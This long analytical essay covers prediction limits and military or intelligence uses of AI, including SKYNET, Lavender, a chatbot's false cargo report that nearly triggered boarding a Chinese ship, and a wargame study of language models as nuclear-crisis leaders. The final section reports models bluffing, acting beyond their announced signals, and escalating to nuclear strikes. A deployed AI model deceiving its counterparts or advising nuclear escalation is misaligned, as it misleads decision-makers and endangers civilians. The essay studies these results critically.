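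Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to look for missing variables (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). One child had earned better grades than predicted, apparently because of support from people outside the immediate family, whom the survey had not covered. Some survey answers were too coarse or wrong, and some important events happened after the last survey interview. These accounts suggest where errors come from, but an interviewer who already knows the outcome can usually find something to explain it.

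National registers provide far more cases. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* introduced life2vec, a 2023 model trained on Danish health and employment records. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and it processes the events in a life as those models process words in a text. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that it predicted deaths with about 78% accuracy, better than the simple models used for comparison. As with sepsis, however, the accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

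A Dutch competition tested all three explanations. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report on 147 researchers who tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams had registers covering about six million people. The organisers scored them with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of predicted births that happened and R is the share of actual births that the model predicted. Gradient-boosted trees won with an F1 of 0.59, while a life2vec-style transformer and a language model trained further on the records each scored 0.57. For the winner, P was 55% and R was 64%. Among 1,000 people of whom 150 have a child, it would pick out about 175 people and be right about 96 of them.

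More cases would hardly have helped, because the winning model improved little once it had data on about 100,000 people. Missing information mattered more. A survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people produced better predictions than the registers, even when the organisers compared both on the same people. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking whether people intended to have a child, which no register records.

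To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even a model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions would have reached an F1 of only 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population. Biological chance therefore explains some, but far from all, of the shortfall. The highest achievable score is probably lower, since the simulation leaves out luck in health, work and finding a partner.

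Neural networks may still do better elsewhere. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that beat traditional models across 18 kinds of prediction, using data on about 65,000 people. The Dutch result is stronger evidence about how trees and networks compare, because rival teams had a strong incentive to make their own method work. Networks can also use information that doesn't fit in a table. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their abilities and schooling about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better.

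### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The Dutch organisers knew whether each person had had a child, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had far less information when it looked for couriers serving al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Its program, SKYNET, is known from 20 secret slides dated June 2012, which The Intercept published in *SKYNET* (2015).

The NSA had records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan and knew that seven of them belonged to couriers. Its SKYNET program described each phone with 80 variables, including how much it travelled, and searched for others that behaved like those seven. The program used a random forest, not a neural network.

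To test the program, analysts left out one courier's phone, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked how highly the omitted phone scored. They repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person, a reasonable approximation when couriers are rare. When they set the cut-off to miss half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%.

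The analysts then added more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

Both rates sound tiny, but they apply to a huge population. Let b be the base rate, h the share of couriers the program finds, and f the false alarm rate. The share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers is

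bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million phones means about 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008% still means about 4,400. The number of real couriers is unknown, so the table uses two guesses, assuming the program finds half of the couriers.

| Real couriers | Flagged correctly | Share of flagged phones that are couriers' at 0.18% | The same share at 0.008% |
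|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even at the lower rate, Pakistan would need to have about 8,800 couriers for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. Such a list could still help analysts decide whom to investigate first, but it would be a terrible way to choose whom to attack.

The rates are also uncertain. Leaving out one phone at a time is a sensible way to use seven examples, and it avoids testing the program on a courier it has already seen. But if the program finds four of seven couriers, the share it would find among couriers in general could easily be anywhere from 20% to 90%. The 0.008% amounts to just eight phones in 100,000. The seven couriers may also have worked in similar ways, in which case the test shows only that the program can find more couriers of the same kind.

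Nobody had verified that the people in the additional examples were couriers, and the analysts had chosen them partly for their travel. A program trained on them would give high scores to people with similar travel patterns.

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel to where they are, so his phone's movements may well resemble a courier's, and the program can identify that pattern correctly but still misclassify the reason for it.

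The NSA was also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. This suggests the scores carried some information. But being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier, and the slides list no verified courier among the other 479.

It isn't known how the agency used the scores. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), an Ars Technica article reposted on Gorilla Radio Blog, has a title that goes well beyond what the slides show. They don't show whether the scores aided human judgement or replaced it, or whether anyone was attacked because of a score. Popular Science adds that the NSA may have since improved the program or dropped it.

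### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. His article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the program had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew that about 10% of the program's identifications were wrong.

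One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, according to the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024). This check could reveal that a woman was now using a suspect's phone, but it couldn't distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reported that the training data had included some civil defence workers.

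If the 10% error rate is right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so the false alarm rate would be about 0.17%, almost the same as SKYNET's first result. Yet 90% of Lavender's identifications would have been correct, compared with well under 1% of SKYNET's if there were 1,000 couriers. The difference comes from the base rate, since suspected militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

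The 10% error rate is an average at one cut-off. People just above the cut-off are less likely to be militants than those at the top of the list, so a commander who lowers it to get more targets also raises the error rate. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that the 10% figure came from the army's internal assessment, which no outsider has audited.

Israel's army did not deny that Lavender existed, but told CNN that it did not use the tool to identify terrorists, according to Tweakers' *Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren*. In June 2024 the army described Lavender as a database for organising and comparing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not by itself make someone a lawful target. The two accounts differ less about the software than about how officers used it. People can treat a database's entries as decisions even when its official role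 is only advisory.

Later evidence added detail but did not settle that dispute. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications describing methods that linked people to armed groups through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. According to TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, a Washington Post investigation described similar cues and reported that soldiers compared photographs taken inside people's homes with the Lavender database. A match would help confirm the identity of the person in the house, but not whether they had been correctly listed.

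War can also make such cues useless. Suppose 2% of men are militants, and that in normal times half of the militants but only 5% of other men keep changing address. A man who keeps moving then has about a 17% chance of being a militant. If fighting forces 90% of both groups to keep moving, that chance falls to 2%, the same as for men in general. A program trained on earlier data would still treat frequent moves as a strong sign. This change in what the same behaviour indicates is called concept shift.

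It is unknown whether Lavender uses a neural network, because the army has not published its design. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that the exact technologies in such systems are often hard to establish. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabeled learning, which several kinds of model can use. His co-author, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, says that the system gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

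In positive-unlabeled learning, the training data contain some known militants and a large number of people whose status is unknown. The program can learn the probability that someone with data x is on the list of known militants, s(x). In the simplest version, this is related to the probability of being a militant, p(x), by

s(x) = c × p(x)

where c is the share of all militants who are already on the list. If s(x) is 10% and the army knows half of the militants, the person has a 20% chance of being one. If it knows only a fifth of them, the chance is 50%. Working out c requires knowing how many undiscovered militants there are. The formula also assumes that the known ones are typical, although an agency is more likely to have discovered the careless.

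### Why a strike rarely checks the label

Doctors treating sepsis never see how the patient would have done on another treatment. Identifying a suspected militant is simpler in principle, because the person either belongs to an armed group or doesn't. But a strike kills the person, who could have been questioned, and may destroy the phone and papers that could have shown whether they did. Evidence sometimes emerges later, for example if an armed group names its dead, but this is unlikely to happen for everyone killed.

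The army's own records may not help either. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster on a +972 investigation, says that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them. It adds that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of strikes. Turkey's government is hostile to Israel's, so these allegations need confirmation from other sources.

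If an army records everyone it kills as a militant, its records will make the software that marked them look perfect. Suppose the army kills 1,000 marked people, of whom 900 are militants and 100 are not, and records all 1,000 as militants. The software's apparent error rate is zero. If developers then retrain it on these records, it learns to mark people like those 100 as militants.

The militants the program misses are just as hard to count, because the army rarely investigates people with low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge, by contrast, the researchers recorded what happened to families regardless of what the models predicted.

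### Whether simpler models do better

A simple model has fewer ways to fit accidents in a small set of examples, so it might seem the safer choice here. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models are better wherever data are scarce and conditions change. He scores a problem on five signs of trouble: relationships that change over time, models that don't transfer between institutions, too little data, unreliable labels and poorly understood causes. At three points or more, he recommends a simple model. For the amount of data, his threshold is

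N / D_eff < 100

where N is the number of samples and D_eff is roughly the number of independent factors that matter. The 100 comes from an old rule of 10 to 20 samples per variable, multiplied by a safety margin.

Whether SKYNET meets the threshold of 100 depends on what one counts as a sample. Its seven couriers and 80 variables give a ratio of 0.09. Counting the 100,000 random phones as well gives about 1,250, which Lukas would class as abundant data. Counting only the couriers is clearly more sensible when targets are rare, but the formula doesn't specify this. The ratio also depends on which variables count towards D_eff. The Fragile Families teams had outcomes for about 2,100 families, which gives a ratio of 0.16 with all 12,942 variables and about 530 with the four in the simple model.

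Lukas reports that his five-part score picked the better kind of model in 13 of 15 fields. Five of the 15, including weather forecasting and board games, are stable fields where complex models were already known to do well. In the other ten, he usually treats the model whose performance drops less as the better one, even if its final score is lower.

Lukas's test on deaths in intensive care shows the effect of this choice. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.760 on patients from later years, while a logistic regression stayed close to 0.74. Lukas judges the regression the better model, though the network still ranked the later patients slightly better. The network scored 0.954 on its own training data, so part of the fall is ordinary overfitting rather than a change in the world. The network also used all the available numerical variables, while the regression used only nine, so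 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type.

Some of the complex models in the comparison were not neural networks. Lukas calls the Epic sepsis program deep learning, for example, but its first version was a logistic regression. Seven of the ten changing fields have a comparison between a simple model and a neural network. After conditions changed, the simple model scored higher in four of them, once by only 0.003, and the network scored higher in three. This split is too even to support a general rule.

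Other evidence is mixed too. In the Dutch competition, a regression on a few basic facts such as age and partnership scored an F1 of 0.19, far behind both the trees and the networks. In the NSA's test, the simplest method, which compared each phone with the average courier, had a false alarm rate of 20%, against 0.18% for the random forest. With only seven couriers, the test can't establish much, but it doesn't favour the simpler method.

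Lukas also proposes training a simple model and a complex one, testing both on data from changed conditions, and adopting the complex one only if it is clearly better. This test doesn't depend on the threshold. Salganik and colleagues give policymakers similar advice. The test works for loans and hospital deaths, where the outcomes eventually become known, but an agency without verified labels can't tell which model performed better.

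A simple model trained on the same wrong labels would make the same mistakes, but people could see more easily what it was doing. If a rule adds ten points for every change of address, an officer can object that half the city has just had to move.

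## Writing intelligence assessments with a chatbot

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about something that a government cannot easily observe, such as what a ship is carrying or what a foreign leader intends. Analysts work from incomplete and sometimes false information, and officials may act on their conclusions within hours. A chatbot, a product built on a large language model, can help at every stage, from finding documents to drafting the report. Its prose is much easier to mistake for an analyst's own conclusion than the scores that SKYNET produced.

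### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026). The forces prepared to act after receiving an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

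According to CNN's account, as retold in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii into a chatbot. The intelligence concerned the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included the nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

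Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that only two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two said that aircraft were already in the air. CNN reported that shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found that it came from a chatbot and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

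CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Pentagon had promoted one such tool, GenAI.mil, for research and for formatting documents, the two tasks the analyst used a chatbot for. But it isn't clear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

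The exact cause of the error is also unknown. One of CNN's sources called it a hallucination, meaning false information that a language model presents as fact. The chatbot may instead have misread an ambiguous entry on the manifest, or repeated a false claim from a document it had found. Some industrial equipment has both civilian and nuclear uses, so "could be used in a weapons programme" might also have become "is for a weapons programme" during the formatting. Each of these faults would need a different fix.

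The incident is poor evidence about how reliable current models are, because it may have involved an old or cheap model and is a single error among an unknown number of answers. One such error in 100 questions would be alarming, but one in 100,000 might be better than people manage. A source told CNN that similar errors had happened before, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct answers.

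Even without chatbots, people have made grave mistakes in assessing weapons. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cites the 2004 Butler Review, which found that several key British judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

### Where a check could have worked

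The easiest check was to open the manifest. The analyst could have found the entry in question and asked a specialist in nuclear equipment what it meant. If the manifest contained nothing suspicious, the claim must have come from somewhere else, and the analyst could have asked the chatbot for the message or web page behind it. A chatbot may invent a reference, but failing to find the source would have given the analyst reason to doubt the claim.

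Like SKYNET's couriers, shipments of nuclear weapons parts are rare, so a report of one needed more checking than a routine claim. If one manifest in 10,000 includes such parts, a chatbot that never misses them but wrongly reports them in one of every 1,000 other manifests is right in only about 9% of its alarms. The ship may already have been under suspicion, which would make an alarm more credible, but probably not enough to justify boarding it without looking at the evidence.

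A second analyst could have reviewed the report before it went out, but Ynetnews's retelling mentions no such review. The reviewer would have needed the chatbot's first answer and the documents behind it, because the finished report might not show the problem. Comparing that first answer with the formatted version would also have shown whether any doubts had been left out.

The officers who received the report had reason to find it plausible, since the United States was fighting Iran over nuclear weapons. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs, because it returns an expected answer so quickly that people stop looking for others. They also describe anchoring, in which people remain influenced by a first alarming report even after later analysis suggests otherwise.

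Officials did eventually ask for the evidence, and that check worked. It came late, but preparing to board a ship takes time, and a missile strike may leave much less time for checking. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that an analyst's note identifying the building as a school had been missed, and that the military's computer systems were not connected. Sources blamed people rather than AI for the strike, as the title of Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, indicates. Both cases involve a failure of provenance, the record of where information came from and what happened to it on the way. In the ship case, a false claim was passed on without its source, and in the school case,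 a correct warning did not reach the people who needed it.

Checks take time, and veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. They also thought that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, may trust them too readily. These are the officials' impressions, not measurements. If a chatbot saves three hours on a report and checking its main claim takes one, the analyst still saves two hours. But an agency that judges analysts by the number of reports they write gives them a reason to skip the check.

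### What the standard format conceals

Intelligence reports have a standard format so that a busy reader can find the main judgement, the confidence in it and the supporting evidence. Readers came to trust the format because the analysts who used it had usually weighed the sources. A chatbot can reproduce the format without weighing them. It may write "we assess with moderate confidence" because reports often contain those words, without anyone having worked out how likely the judgement is to be right.

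Intelligence Community Directive 203 is a rule for American intelligence agencies, meant to keep the judgement and its evidence together. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* explains that the directive contains nine standards of tradecraft, the working methods of intelligence analysis. The first requires a report to describe the quality and credibility of its sources and identify which sources support which judgements. Others require analysts to explain the basis for their confidence, consider other explanations, and separate information from judgement. Each agency must also evaluate its reports against the standards.

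SC Media argues that generated text undermines this system. An evaluator can ask a human author which source supports a sentence and why the author rejected another explanation, but if a chatbot wrote the sentence, nobody may know the answers. This is a real weakness, but the analyst is still responsible, because a person chose the question and sent out the answer. An agency could require its software to attach a source to every factual sentence, which would make evaluation easier than it is with many human reports.

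If the analyst had followed the first standard, the report on the ship would have named the source for its central claim, and a reader could have asked to see that source. It is unclear whether the directive covered this report, which came from a military command rather than an agency such as the CIA. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

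### When several reports are really one

Analysts often gain confidence when several sources agree, but this works only if the sources could have been wrong separately. Let O₀ be the odds that a claim is true before any reports arrive. Suppose each report is L times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. After n independent reports, the odds are

O_n = O₀ × L^n

Suppose the chance that a ship is carrying weapons components is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that L is 20, meaning a report of the components is 20 times as likely if they are aboard as if they aren't. One report raises the chance to about 17%, two independent reports raise it to about 80%, and three raise it to about 99%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the chance stays at about 17%.

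A chatbot that combines public and secret material can hide such repetition. For example, if two sailors discussed a rumour they had read online, the website and the intercepted conversation would look like two separate sources, and the conversation would seem impressive because it was secret. There is no evidence that this happened with the Chinese ship, but a reader of the finished report could not have ruled it out.

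The problem gets worse once a report enters a database. Another analyst's chatbot may find it and repeat the claim in a second report, which seems to confirm the first. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of several models. That would help catch a random mistake by one model, but not a false document that all of them read.

News coverage of the incident also shows how repetition can be mistaken for confirmation. At least seven other outlets repeated CNN's story, but their articles add little evidence that the incident happened. CNN's four sources may not be fully independent, since some could have heard about it from the same colleague.

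Details also changed as the story spread. The New Republic turned one source's remark that the report "almost started a war" into a near miss with World War III. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, but the article itself blames the chatbot. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three US senators later wrote that the Pacific command had distributed the report, but in the other accounts the command supplied only the original intelligence.

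### What to tell ministers and officials

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned Hughes and colleagues to study how to communicate AI-derived findings to decision-makers. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts and officials, individually or in groups, then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. The officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using made-up results from an imaginary AI system that sorted material into categories.

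The officials examined the AI's findings much more critically than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its findings as a reason to investigate, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action. All were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and wanted other evidence to support them.

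The exercise had only 16 participants, who may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. They also knew which findings came from AI. The recipients of the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that commanders treated the report as accurate. Officials' caution about AI does little good if they don't know which conclusions came from it.

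Labelling every use of AI would not solve this. Readers would soon ignore a label that appeared both on reports whose spelling a chatbot had corrected and on reports whose conclusions it had supplied. Hughes and colleagues want formal guidance on when to mention AI, and they argue that this should depend on how much the AI influenced the judgement. By that test, the report on the ship clearly needed a label, preferably beside the claim about the cargo.

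The study also recommends presenting the technical detail in layers, with a main report that any official can understand and further information about the system for those who want it. In the exercise, people with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One official felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision. The study therefore proposes basic training, short expert briefings before important meetings, and a formal programme for approving AI systems.

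Another proposal is to reduce the technical measures to one rating. The analyst would use figures such as error rates to summarise the system's accuracy and past consistency, then combine the two into a single statement of confidence. This suits a minister with little time to read, but a single rating, like an average score for weather forecasts, can hide poor performance on particular tasks. A system that is 93% accurate overall might identify equipment with possible nuclear uses only 60% of the time, and an official deciding whether to board a ship that may be carrying such equipment needs to know the lower figure.

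A chatbot is also harder to rate than the system in the exercise. If a program sorts messages into two categories, researchers can test it on thousands of examples with known answers. But an analyst can ask a chatbot almost anything, so its accuracy on past questions may not hold for the next one.

### The case for using the tools

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their analysts can read. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could itself break British standards, which require assessments to be comprehensive. Analysts told them that time pressure already limits their searches to the sources that seem most relevant, and that much public information goes unused.

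John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has made a similar argument about speed. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports him as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. He is right that doing without AI also has risks, since an unread message may contain the only warning of an attack, but this is a stronger argument for using a chatbot to find the message than for letting it decide what the message means.

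The figures for the benefits are weaker than the argument. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 American study which estimated that an analyst could save more than 45 days a year if AI helped with tasks such as transcription and research, but that projection predates today's language models. In early 2026 a Chinese company claimed to have used public ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 military movements within days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This illustrates the volume that software can handle, but the company supplied the figures, and a count of movements doesn't measure accuracy. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's watchdog, lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the agency that analyses satellite images has adopted Maven, but it is classified.

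Triage, or sorting material by importance, could help an analyst find many more of the documents that matter. Suppose 50 of 10,000 documents matter and the analyst has time to read 500. Reading 500 at random would turn up two or three of the 50. If a tool ranked 40 of the 50 in its top 500, the analyst would find those 40. The other 460 documents would take some time to read, but they couldn't mislead anyone who read them properly.

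The ten important documents that the tool missed are harder to notice. If the analyst also read 200 of the 9,500 rejected documents, chosen at random, the chance of finding any of the ten would be only about one in five. An agency could test the tool better by adding documents it already knows are important and counting how many reach the top. Hughes and colleagues warn that a tool tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material, so the test should include documents about unfamiliar kinds of threat.

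### Opening the source

Triage is relatively safe because the analyst can open the documents that the tool selects. Other tasks allow such a comparison to different degrees.

| Task | What the analyst can compare | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search and triage | Each result with the question | An important document stays unread |
| Translation | The translation with the original, if a linguist helps | An error remains in a passage that nobody rechecks |
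| Summary | The summary with the full text | The summary omits a caveat |
| Judgement from several sources | Each stated fact with its source | The facts are right but the conclusion does not follow |

For the first three tasks, an analyst can concentrate on the passages that matter most. A linguist can check the one sentence that might justify boarding a ship without retranslating the whole 200-page file. Checking a summary for omissions takes longer, because a missing caveat could be anywhere in the original, and reading all of it would remove much of the benefit of having a summary.

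In the last task, the analyst has to produce a conclusion, and no document contains the right answer. Suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps, the buyer has a link to a government laboratory, and the ship has changed its route. An analyst could confirm all three facts and still not know whether the pumps were for weapons, medical equipment or food packaging. A chatbot can help by listing innocent explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them, and a silly suggestion wastes only a minute of the analyst's time. Hughes and colleagues likewise suggest using AI to challenge assessments.

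By 2024 American agencies thought that people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", according to the headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). A chatbot may still give a tip worth investigating. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials could investigate by going back to the intelligence, which took little more than time. Boarding the ship would have revealed its actual cargo, but only after the United States had risked a confrontation with China.

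## Advising leaders in a nuclear crisis

As with the report on the Chinese ship, a leader's staff in a nuclear crisis can check individual facts, such as whether a submarine has left port, but they can't check the advice, because they can't look up whether a threat will make the other side back down or strike first.

### A record without failures

No war between nuclear-armed states has escalated to a nuclear exchange, so there are no examples of the outcome leaders most need to avoid. A record of, say, 20 serious crises without nuclear use can't rule out a fairly high risk. If each crisis had carried a 14% chance of nuclear use, all 20 would still have ended without it about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Payne (2026) adds in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo against nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because people can study only the crises it survived.

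No past nuclear crisis ended in nuclear war, so a network trained on them would have only examples in which every policy appeared to work. In 1962 President Kennedy responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba by blockading the island instead of bombing it, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Nobody knows what bombing would have led to, and historians disagree about how much of the peaceful outcome was due to judgement and how much to luck. The records are also uneven, with 43 hours of recorded meetings from Kennedy and his advisers but much sparser surviving notes from the Soviet leadership.

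Soviet intelligence tried to calculate the danger of war by computer in the early 1980s. In Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing to strike first. For example, they counted lit windows at defence ministries at night and watched for blood drives. Their reports were fed into a computer model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. According to a 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items. Soviet experts considered 60% safe and anything below 40% dangerous, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45%.

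People chose the weights in the RYAN model, which was not a neural network. They based them partly on what they thought had decided the Second World War. Training would not have helped, because there were no nuclear attacks to train on, and for the same reason nobody could check whether 45% meant danger. The inputs were also poor. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that his colleagues in London reported alarming signs they didn't believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. How close the war scare of 1983 came to war is still disputed, so the episode can't show how much harm the model did.

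### Three language models in 21 crises

Language models can give advice about situations that have never happened, because their training data include a lot of writing about strategy. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

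Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (what its country announced) and an action (what its country did). Both sides chose at the same time, without seeing the other's move. Payne could measure bluffing by comparing a model's signals with its actions.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, based on one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each option a value, but the models saw only the descriptions. Some of the rungs were:

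- −95: complete surrender
- 0: all forces return to their positions before the crisis
- 80: a full-scale conventional assault
- 125: an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration
- 450: a tactical nuclear strike on a military target
- 725: several tactical strikes
- 850: a threat to destroy major cities
- 1,000: a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres

Each action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each column covers 14 cases, counting both sides of a model's game against itself, so each case accounts for about 7 percentage points.

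| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, after choosing escalation levels 950 and 725, because accidents raised the level both times.

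Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent retreat. After an action at level 125 or above, the other side lowered its own level only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

The models also bluffed in different ways. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder, but in the middle of the ladder 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 mostly did what it said. In games without a deadline it usually announced restraint, and it lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, and its typical highest action rose from 175 to 900. A test without deadlines would have made it look far more cautious than it was.

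### Two meanings of 95%

Payne uses the study's most quoted figure, 95%, for two different results. One is the share of games with mutual nuclear signalling, in which both sides reached at least 125. The other is the share with "tactical nuclear use", in which at least one side reached 450. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported the second. Both can be true, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games. In the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

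However, counting every option at 450 or above as nuclear use is misleading, because the options at 850 and 950 are only threats to destroy cities. Three times in the tournament, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be lower than 95%.

### Whether the game rewarded escalation

Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted as only 350 until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so an early strike made later threats count for more. The models received the changes in territory but not the numbers.

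A real leader also has to consider the dead. Let w₀ and w₁ be the chances of winning without and with escalation, and q₀ and q₁ the chances of an all-out nuclear war. If winning is worth V and such a war would do D units of harm, escalation makes sense only if

(w₁ − w₀) × V > (q₁ − q₀) × D

If D is 1,000 times V, even turning certain defeat into certain victory justifies raising the chance of all-out war by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Payne's victory rules did not count D, so a country could destroy its opponent's cities and still win, unless both sides launched on the same turn. The harm could affect a model's choices only if its training led it to consider the deaths anyway.

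The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Another described the overthrow of the government and included the line "all options must be considered". Both scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. In a third scenario, Claude explained a threat against cities partly by citing its instructions, which said that the opportunity might not come again.

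The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules don't fully explain the results. One copy of GPT-5.2 slowly lost territory to another for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The deadlines and alarming briefings are also realistic, since leaders in a crisis would get both. The study is better evidence that a model's advice can change greatly with the briefing than that models generally lean towards nuclear war.

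The models may also have treated the crisis as a game, in which a bold move has no real consequences. Human players also know that nobody will die, and they may take risks that they would never take in office. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962, but human players lack most of that fear too. Payne did not have people play the same games, so he could not determine how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

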